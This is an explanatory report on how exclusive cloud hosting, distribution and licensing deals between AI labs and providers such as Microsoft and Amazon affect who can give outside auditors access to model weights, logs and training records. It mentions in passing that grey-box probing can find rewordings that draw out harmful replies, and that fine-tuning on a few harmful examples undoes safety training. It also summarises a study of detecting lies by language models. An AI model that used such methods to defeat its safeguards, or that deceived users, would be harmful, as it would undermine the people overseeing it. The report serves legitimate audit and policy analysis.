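# How exclusive cloud partnerships affect outside safety audits of AI

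## Labs, cloud providers and outside inspectors

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train and run them largely on other companies' machines. The owners are mostly cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which rent out computing under contract. People in the field call the model-building companies labs. A lab's host is a cloud provider whose data centres train, store or run the lab's model.

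This arrangement complicates outside checks of whether a model is safe. The lab wrote the code and decides who may test the model, but the host owns the disks that store it and the chips that run it. A business customer may have the only complete record of what the model did in its offices. Some contracts have also made one company the only host or only seller of a lab's models. Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI's models lasted until April 2026. When exclusivity ends, copies and records can spread across more hosts, and an inspector may have more companies to ask.

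This section concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI models that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop out of the class without changing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for a British defence think tank that Google supported, uses "model" for the trained neural network and "system" for the model combined with an interface, data feeds and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, so the question of whom to ask for access arises mainly with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through interfaces that a company controls.

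### Why labs rent

Developers train a neural network by showing it enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. Thousands of chips share the work and continually exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together. *Apertus* (2025) is the technical report on an open model, well below the frontier in scale, that was trained at a Swiss supercomputing centre. Training the larger version took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which its developers put at roughly 90 days on 4,096 processors.

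Frontier labs work with far more computing power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI compiled from satellite images and permits, ranks a site at New Carlisle first. It can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about four times in five, and one site may serve many jobs at once. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately, and the two often differ. Oracle owns the Stargate site at Abilene that OpenAI uses, and Microsoft shares its Fairwater site in Atlanta with OpenAI. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, which also develops models, but the listed user is Anthropic. Meta owns the sites it uses.

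Labs rent computing capacity partly because a lab that waited for its own data center would be short of chips in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is fast for construction but slow for the AI industry, where the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record grows about tenfold in two years.

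Labs also rent computing from cloud providers for financial reasons. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade (Fortune, 2026), and in its stock-market filing it expects to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026). A young company can more easily promise such sums as rent, paid as revenue arrives, than raise them up front. The filing also includes plans for Anthropic's own data centres, so the current split between lab and host may not last.

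### One model, three services

An imaginary lab rents a block of chips from one cloud provider, Host A, and trains a model there over three months. It then sells the model through three services. The first is the lab's own website and programming interface, which run on Host A's machines. The second is Host A's managed model service, the kind of service, like Amazon Bedrock, through which a cloud provider offers labs' models to its own customers. The third is a managed model service at a rival provider, Host B. An insurance company signs up with Host B and builds the model into its claims-handling software.

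The weights are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has them and the code to run them can run the model. In the example, Host A has one copy on its disks. Host B probably has another, unless its service passes each request back to the lab's machines. Encryption and contract terms may keep a host from reading the copy it stores.

Logs are stored records of what users, models and staff did, including prompts, outputs, account activity and tool calls (a model's requests to other software, such as a payment system). The lab has logs of what people type into its own website, but when a clerk at the insurance company uses the model, the logs are in the insurer's systems and perhaps also at Host B, and the lab may never see either set.

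The training run is the computation that produced the weights, together with its code, data, hardware records and checkpoints. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights partway through, which an examiner can use to work out when an ability appeared. Brundage and colleagues also list compute records among the things a lab might show an auditor, including a comparison of the computing it declared with the computing recorded in the logs. A lab can supply both figures itself, but then the auditor has to trust the lab, so the host's meters are the obvious second source.

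### Evaluators, auditors and investigators

An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do. The request usually comes from the lab before a release, or from a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators typically test whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack. They need access to the working model, and ideally to a second version with weaker safety training, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do.

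An auditor uses information that the public does not have to check whether a lab's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Insurers, investors, large customers and regulators want the findings because they must rely on the lab. Suppose the imaginary lab claims that only forty employees can reach the weights. The auditor needs access records and interviews with staff to check this, because testing the model would not show who can reach the weights. Since the weights are stored on Host A's disks, the auditor also needs some account of what Host A's administrators can do.

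An incident investigator starts from harm that has already happened. Suppose the insurer's software has refused several hundred valid claims, and a regulator or a claimant's lawyer wants to know why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, stress that the findings must withstand challenge in court or before a regulator, so the investigator has to show where each record came from and that nobody altered it. The useful evidence is the model version, the instructions in force that day, the documents the model retrieved and the tool calls it made. The full text the model was processing when it failed is lost unless somebody saved it, and an unannounced update by the provider can make the failure impossible to reproduce.

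Auditing and incident investigation can overlap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before release, but Brundage and colleagues want audits to continue throughout a model's working life, with extra reviews after serious incidents. The tasks still differ, because an auditor can sample a lab's practices, while an investigator has to reconstruct one particular event and cannot switch to a better-documented one.

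### Four kinds of access

How much these people can learn depends on what they are allowed to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later work often borrows or adapts their scheme.

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The auditor can then test whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent when a user presents the request as part of a story, which the lab's published documents cannot settle. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often work with this level of access, while a lab's own teams may see everything. Black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because no finite set of queries covers all possible inputs.

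Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These probabilities show an auditor how close the model came to answering a request it refused, which the refusal alone doesn't reveal. The auditor can then see which rewording made a harmful reply more likely and push further in that direction, an attack that Casper and colleagues list as unavailable to a black-box auditor. An auditor without the probabilities could estimate them by repeating a question thousands of times, so part of the advantage is needing fewer queries.

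White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of this access with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. A black-box auditor who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only collect examples, and finding no difference in them proves little. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails throughout the network, the model probably does not encode the user's politics and so cannot tailor its answers to them. An auditor who sees only some of the activations cannot rule out that the others contain this information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods remain imperfect.

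Full access also lets inspectors fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This helps them check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around a model: training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It is separate from access to the weights, and an auditor may have either without the other. It helps auditors find where a fault came from. Audits of widely used training sets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. The weights don't include a record of the training data, so a white-box auditor without that data would struggle to trace a fault to such material.

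Researchers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access. Hurel and colleagues put it under grey-box, as do Charnock and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box. Fine-tuning is best seen as grey-box access when the auditor works through an interface and the weights stay on the lab's servers, and it is white-box when the auditor has a copy of the model. The classification of training data also varies, with Hurel and colleagues counting it as white-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean having the logs and prompts of a deployed system without the model's internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" without listing what is included therefore guarantees very little.

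Casper and colleagues argued from a survey of methods, while Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model being audited. When the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditing network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

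When the task was instead to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input, an auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. In a third test, auditors looked for lies by four large language models. Their score was the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the models' internals, they averaged 0.90. With a view of one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing. On kinds of lie absent from their training, even the best-equipped auditors fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

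Casper and colleagues seem right about cases where an auditor has reason to distrust the lab, but their argument seems too sweeping if it is read as a call for full access in every audit. The first two tests used tiny classifiers and artificial data, so their figures will not carry over to a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to logs, documents or training data, which are much of what an auditor might seek from a host.

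### Who may hold the evidence

Hosts get little attention in this literature. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imaginary case that includes no cloud provider. In it, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its prompts and logs, the lab can test whether poisoned training data was to blame, and a regulator sees only outputs unless the others cooperate. Brundage and colleagues focus on auditing developers and exclude companies that only deploy other people's models. They do include computing hardware among the things an auditor should examine, and in the running example that hardware belongs to Host A.

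The table applies the example to all three parties. The entries for the host are based on where the machines are located, but what a real host keeps or can read depends on the service and the contract.

| Evidence | Lab | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The current model, earlier versions and checkpoints | Stored copies at Host A and probably Host B, which the host may or may not be able to read | None; the insurer only sends requests |
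| Logs | Prompts and outputs from its own website and interface; perhaps nothing from the hosts' services | Account, billing and machine activity; perhaps prompts and outputs from its managed model service | Its own prompts, instructions, retrieved documents and tool calls, if it saved them |
| Training records | Code, data, settings, training logs and internal test results | Records of chips, storage and network use; perhaps stored copies of data and checkpoints | None, unless it fine-tuned the model on its own examples |

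## What the hosting and licensing contracts say

News reports often call a deal between a lab and a cloud provider exclusive without stating which part is. Four kinds of term matter to an inspector, and one can end while the other three stay in force. For example, Microsoft lost its exclusive rights over OpenAI's models in April 2026 but kept its right to use them.

### Hosting, distribution, licences and spending

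An exclusive hosting clause requires a lab to use one host for some or all of its computing, so the lab's weights and machine records build up in that host's data centres. In the imaginary example of the lab with two hosts, such a clause would have kept the model off Host B's machines.

Exclusive distribution lets only one host sell access to a lab's model or product. It can exist without exclusive hosting, since a lab could train on three companies' machines and still sell through one. Customers sign the host's contract and send their requests through its systems. Many of these sales are for access to the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

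A model licence lets another company hold or use a lab's model and related technology. A host with a licence can build the model into its own products, and it may keep that right after the lab moves its computing elsewhere. If the licence is exclusive, the lab cannot grant the same right to anyone else. A licence can give an inspector a second company to ask for access, but that company may need the lab's consent before it shows the model to an outsider. Whether it does depends on confidentiality and sublicensing clauses, which companies rarely publish.

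A spending commitment obliges a lab to buy a stated amount of computing, which gives the host revenue but no rights in the model. The commitment still affects where the model runs, because a lab that must pay for capacity has good reason to use it. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes technical barriers that also discourage a lab from moving. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only in that company's cloud, and a lab that changes chips has to rewrite the software that controls them. Even a lab whose contract lets it leave may therefore find leaving slow and expensive.

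### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Sources disagree about whether it became OpenAI's only host then or in 2023, but the 2019 date is better supported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023. FTC staff date it to the start of the partnership, with a reaffirmation in January 2023, and cite the companies' own announcements from both years. The move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, took time. A change to OpenAI's public code in December 2020, 17 months after the 2019 announcement, still carried the note "move to azure".

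The early exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI was mutual. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use and said in 2020 that it was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, and no other cloud provider could sell the API.

In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI ended exclusive hosting. Microsoft instead received a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing work before going to a competitor. Microsoft still kept its licence and its exclusive hold on API sales, and announced that these would run through 2030.

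OpenAI (2025) announced a larger revision on 28 October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. API products stayed exclusive to Azure, including any that OpenAI developed with other companies, but OpenAI could now sell its other products on any cloud. It could also supply the API to US national security agencies through whichever cloud they used, though this exception gave the agencies no right to inspect anything.

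The present terms date from 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it may now serve all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and each product must launch on Azure before any other cloud unless it needs capabilities that Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide. Read literally, this wording means Microsoft must be both unable and unwilling to provide them before a product can launch first on another cloud. Microsoft's licence to models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

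| Date | Hosting | Sales channels | Microsoft's licence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Microsoft only | Microsoft is the only cloud provider selling the API | Exclusive | On reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| January 2025 | Other hosts allowed; Microsoft has first refusal | API still exclusive to Azure | Exclusive | 2030, with the AGI clause still in place |
| October 2025 | No right of first refusal; $250 billion of new Azure purchases | API exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI | Models and products, 2032; research, 2030 or verified AGI if sooner |
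| 27 April 2026 | Any host; Microsoft is "primary" | All products on any cloud, first on Azure | Non-exclusive | Models and products, 2032; no announced date for research |

OpenAI's plans to sell through Amazon seem to have prompted the April changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites reporting by The Information that Microsoft feared those plans would breach the Azure contract. Before the April changes, OpenAI had already arranged in mid-2025 to run services on Google's cloud and announced an Amazon deal in February 2026, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

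*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but it almost certainly describes the April deal. Every term in the article matches the April announcement: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use other clouds, the Azure-first rule and the capped payments through 2030. Ten days later, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traced the relationship up to that week and placed the latest revision in April.

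Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. An inspector trying to find out which companies have rights over an OpenAI model would still have to start with Microsoft, but would now have to check other companies too.

### Research IP and the expert panel

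Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end in 2030 or when a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, though definitions vary a lot.

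OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. The category also covered models intended only for internal use or research. Apart from those models, it excluded model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and anything related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to everything excluded.

Under this definition, Microsoft's rights to a model depended partly on what OpenAI planned to do with it. The licence that lasts to 2032 covered the weights of models OpenAI meant to sell, but a model kept for OpenAI's own researchers counted as research, and Microsoft's rights to it could lapse years earlier. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before it releases anything, and a safety evaluator who hoped to examine such a model through Microsoft could not have relied on the longer licence.

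The April 2026 announcement covers "models and products" and does not mention research IP. The 2030 date may still apply, or the companies may have replaced it in an unpublished part of the contract.

The expert panel had a commercial purpose. Before October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, although the declaration would reduce Microsoft's rights. The October terms required an independent panel to verify it. Verified AGI would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's research rights, and Microsoft's exclusive API sales were also due to end at AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, which Microsoft had a reason to resist, so letting outsiders decide made sense for both.

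The announcement did not name the panel's members, define AGI or describe what evidence the panel would see. The panel would almost certainly have had to study OpenAI's most advanced systems, possibly including unreleased ones, so it was the closest thing in the published terms to an outside inspection written into a hosting contract. But it would have been a poor substitute for a safety audit, because a model well short of AGI can still be dangerous, and an assessment of its abilities would reveal little about the lab's safeguards.

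Microsoft still had its API exclusivity when the terms changed in April 2026, so the panel apparently never had a declaration to verify. OpenAI then made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and both Foley and The Decoder report that the AGI clause is gone. The panel therefore had nothing left to decide, unless an unpublished research clause still refers to it.

### Amazon's exclusive right to sell OpenAI Frontier

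Amazon gained an exclusive right to distribute an OpenAI product in February 2026, two months before Microsoft's exclusivity ended. According to Foley, the deal made Amazon Web Services (AWS) the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

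The deal gives Amazon a right to distribute one product, Frontier. OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself, and it can sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's technology through 2032, but no similar licence for Amazon has been announced. The deal also did not make Amazon the only host.

Amazon's right is hard to reconcile with the Azure-first rule. OpenAI agreed in April that its products would ship first on Azure, yet AWS is the only outside cloud that may distribute Frontier. The contracts may exempt Frontier, or may treat running a product on Azure as different from letting Microsoft sell it, but this is unclear from the published summaries. The summaries do show that OpenAI's permission to use any cloud lifted Microsoft's restrictions and did not necessarily cancel a promise to Amazon.

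Amazon's right over Frontier is the only exclusive right that still appears to be in force in the published terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, since Microsoft has priority on Azure and a non-exclusive licence. A company investigating a misbehaving team of Frontier agents may therefore need records from Amazon even if a different host trained the underlying model. Amazon's role is also growing beyond Frontier. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the day of the April announcement that OpenAI's models would reach Amazon Bedrock customers within weeks.

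### Anthropic's hosts

Anthropic gets its computing from several companies, and none of them has an announced exclusive right to host or sell its models. Its deals are mainly spending commitments that come with investments from the same companies.

Amazon has the longest-running of the large deals. Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" for its most important work and has committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon announced at the same time, in April 2026, that it would add to the $8 billion it had already invested in Anthropic, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. Amazon's customers can use Claude through Bedrock or through a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS.

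Google agreed in the same month to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion immediately and the rest as milestones are met. According to Fortune, court documents show that Google already owned about 14% of Anthropic and that its contract caps the stake at 15%. Anthropic also made an agreement in April with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists that agreement without a dollar figure. In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft has since built Claude into some of its Copilot assistants.

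Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 gave firmer figures for these promises. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay for whether it uses the capacity or not. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI accounted for at least $389.9 billion of that, and the smaller suppliers included Nscale and Lambda. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, adds that the filing describes when Anthropic can cancel and when it must pay regardless, which earlier announcements had left unclear.

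Anthropic's amended IPO filing in November listed separate minimum payments for the three largest cloud providers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money only as each provider delivers the capacity. The Amazon figure is consistent with the announced commitment of more than $100 billion, and the Microsoft figure is well above the $30 billion commitment of a year earlier.

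Google's minimum is larger than Amazon's, although Anthropic describes Amazon as its primary provider. The contracts may cover different periods, and a minimum doesn't predict actual use. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a provider described as "primary" in a press release does most of the computing.

Totals for Anthropic's obligations vary because they count different things and the company keeps signing deals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its $900.9 billion total from an amendment of 10 November and includes leases as well as purchases. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Much of the rest is uncertain. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of commitments in the early November amendment depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals,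 or could be terminated.

The agreements with SpaceX are the easiest to end. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can give 90 days' notice of termination, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. A large share of Anthropic's computing could therefore move to another host within about three months. The old host might then have no reason to keep records that a later investigator could need, unless the contract required it to.

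The investments have not given these companies ordinary shareholder votes. Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this stock as mainly strategic business partners. Any influence a host has over Anthropic's decisions, including whom to admit for an audit, has to come from other sources, such as contract terms or control over scarce chips.

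### What FTC staff found in the contracts

FTC staff are among the few outsiders who have read the agreements, not just the companies' press releases, and written about them publicly. In January 2024 the commission issued compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The commission asked for every agreement, including side letters, and for internal documents on exclusivity and influence.

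The FTC published the staff report in January 2025, using information the companies supplied until September 2024. The report does not cover later revisions to the contracts, so its findings about exclusivity do not show what is in force now. Staff also removed many names and details to protect trade secrets. They often write that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so a reader cannot tell whether the term applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

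Some hosts had rights to be consulted, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI. FTC staff noted that hosts varied in how they used such rights and that the effect on a lab's daily work could also vary.

Staff found that at least one lab had to keep the models on its host's cloud equal to those on its own service, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it on the host's platform. A host normally needs time to install and check a model before launch, so under a term like this it would probably have the model, or at least working access to it, during the weeks when outside evaluators test it. Staff did not report how long before release any host received a model.

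The contracts also gave hosts a close view of how labs work. Multiple partnerships gave the host access to some of the lab's core technology, a category in which staff include models, training methods and source code. In some cases the host could test or commercialise it. Staff also found documents describing direct access to model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. One host saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Another planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the result in 2023, saying Microsoft could carry on by itself if OpenAI disappeared because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

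People carried much of this knowledge between the companies. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. A respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and IP. An engineer who has worked inside a lab for a year may know which tests it ran and which results worried its staff. An investigator might learn more by interviewing that engineer than by reading the host's stored files, if the engineer's confidentiality agreement allowed the interview.

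Hosts also received commercial information, including revenue trends and customer numbers for a lab's own API. A host that runs a managed model service can see which models its customers use, and at least one compared usage of its own models with usage of other companies' models on its service when making business decisions. One respondent worried in an internal document that hosts might end up "cloning" a partner's research. Staff treated this information mainly as a possible advantage over competitors and did not ask whether it would help a safety inspector.

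These findings weaken the argument that auditors should not get deeper access because models and methods are too sensitive for anyone outside the lab to see. In more than one partnership, the lab had already given access to some of them to a host that built competing products. A lab could fairly reply that its host had invested billions of dollars, needed some of the material to run the service and had accepted detailed contractual duties. Those are reasons to set strict conditions for auditors, but not to show an auditor under equally strict conditions less than a competitor.

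The commissioners disagreed about part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2025) welcomed the report's account of the partnerships as more detailed than anything previously available, but dissented from Section 5, where staff discuss the possible effects on competition, including the effects of hosts' access to sensitive information. Ferguson also filed a partial dissent, and became the agency's chairman days later. The disagreement makes the description of the contract terms in Section 4 safer to rely on than the warnings staff drew from it. Staff called the warnings "areas to watch" and made no finding of illegal conduct.

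Holyoak also suggested that the commission might later study whether contracts between these companies include terms or design requirements that restrict speech in consumer products. The staff report leaves open the wider question of how far a host can use its contract to shape a model's behaviour.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether it could review the same three partnerships as mergers. It dropped the Amazon–Anthropic case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small to qualify. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. None of the three inquiries led to merger conditions, which might have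 been one way to require outside access.

### Terms on auditors, regulators and safety inspection

Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions an auditor, a regulator or a safety inspection. The October 2025 terms mention safety once, where they extend Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were or who would check them. The reported terms of Anthropic's deals concern money, capacity, chips and sales channels. The FTC staff report describes no audit right in the contracts it covers.

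There is no public case of a hosting contract blocking an inspection. This is weak evidence that the contracts are harmless, because an auditor who was blocked would probably be under a confidentiality agreement, and a lab that expected its contract to block an audit might never invite the auditor. No audit clause has been published either, but one may exist. Large business customers often negotiate the right to audit their cloud providers, for instance to check data security, and a lab could have done the same. That right might not extend to an outside evaluator who wanted to examine the model.

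Most of the contract language remains secret. Microsoft and OpenAI summarised their April 2026 agreement in five bullet points, which leave out confidentiality, record-keeping, access by third parties and what happens to stored material when the contract ends. In the FTC report, the names of companies and products are redacted, and sometimes whole passages are too. Fuller texts are most likely to be in exhibits to stock-market filings, since American securities rules generally require a company to file the contracts on which its business substantially depends. The same rules let it redact terms that are commercially sensitive and not material to investors, which could easily include a clause about auditors.

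The FTC could read the agreements because it had the power to demand them from both sides. An auditor hired by a lab has no such power and must ask to see the contract. The lab may need its cloud provider's permission to share it, because commercial contracts commonly forbid either party from disclosing the terms.

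## Who holds the weights and how an outsider could inspect them

An auditor who wants white-box access needs a company that has the weights, can read them and is free to show them. There may be no company that meets all three conditions. A host can store an encrypted copy without having the key, and a host that can read its copy may have promised the lab never to show it to anyone.

### Encrypted weights on rented machines

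A lab that rents chips can encrypt its weights before storing them on the host's disks and keep the key, so that the host cannot read the stored file. But chips do not normally do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so whenever the lab runs the model, its software fetches the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips' memory. While the model runs, the weights are readable on machines that the host owns. An administrator who controlled the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, could in principle copy them. Cloud providers use access controls and special hardware to prevent this, but the lab largely has to trust the providers' assurances that these protections work.

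The lab can normally approve an inspection on its own, because it can open an account for the auditor on the machines it rents. It would need the host's agreement if the auditor wanted to enter the building, attach equipment or examine the host's own software.

Some Claude models offered through Microsoft seem to run in roughly this way. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's managed model service, can choose a version of Claude hosted on Azure. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Azure infrastructure then handles the whole request, including the computation on the chips. But Anthropic "operates the inference", meaning it runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and Microsoft describes the same division of work. InfoQ (2026) also reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety team even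 when Azure hosts the model. These arrangements suggest that Anthropic controls the weights, although a company can operate a model without being the only one to hold the encryption keys.

### Copies that the host runs

Amazon Bedrock runs each lab's models in a separate account that Amazon sets up and the lab cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An auditor with a lab's full cooperation could therefore examine the lab's own copy of a model but not the copy that Bedrock customers use.

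Amazon says its own staff cannot see a customer's prompts or the model's replies either. In December 2025 it described Mantle, the software that runs models for Bedrock. Mantle prevents such access by leaving out the usual remote login tools and accepting only software with an approved signature, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions exceptions to the no-access rule for particular models.

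AWS's promise about operators covers customers' data. For the weights, AWS claims only that the services handling them have attestation, meaning signed evidence of which software is running. Attestation makes it harder to swap in other software unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that Amazon can't obtain the weights, since somebody has to load them into the service.

If Mantle works as described, even an auditor with Amazon's support could not log in and look at the model's activations. Amazon would first have to build, sign and deploy a version of the software with inspection tools, probably on machines that served no customers. It would also need the lab's permission, unless its contract already allowed such use of the model.

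An auditor who settles for the lab's copy has to check that it matches the one in Bedrock. The usual way is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. But a host may convert the weights to a different number format to suit its chips, and the hashes would then differ even though nobody had tampered with the model. The auditor would need a signed record of the conversion, or would have to convert the lab's copy the same way and compare the results.

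An auditor can't tell from a service's name who runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, Google sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic. The auditor therefore has to ask which form a company bought. Microsoft hosts some other companies' models itself, under each model's licence terms, but leaves the operation of Claude to Anthropic.

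### Microsoft's licensed copy

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment. It tells customers that these deployments do not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, and says that its AI platforms have no connection to the models' developers while the models are running.

So far this resembles Bedrock, but Microsoft's licence also lets it build OpenAI's models into its own products, so some Microsoft engineers can very probably read the weights of at least some of those models. Engineers who adapt a model to a product often fine-tune it or change how it runs on the chips, which they can hardly do with a sealed copy. The FTC staff report offers some indirect support for this view. One host had listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" and the use of its partner's models for research among possible collaborations. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers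 work with the partner on faster inference and better fine-tuning. The names are redacted, so these passages may not concern Microsoft.

| Form of custody | Who can read the weights | Who would have to consent to an inspection | What the companies promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps encrypted weights on rented machines | The lab; the host only if it can reach the memory of a running machine | The lab, and the host for entry to its buildings or systems | For Claude hosted on Azure: Anthropic operates the model |
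| The host runs a copy in its managed service | The host's software; whether its staff can is unclear | Probably both companies | For Bedrock: the lab has no access, and Amazon's operators cannot see customers' data, with some exceptions |
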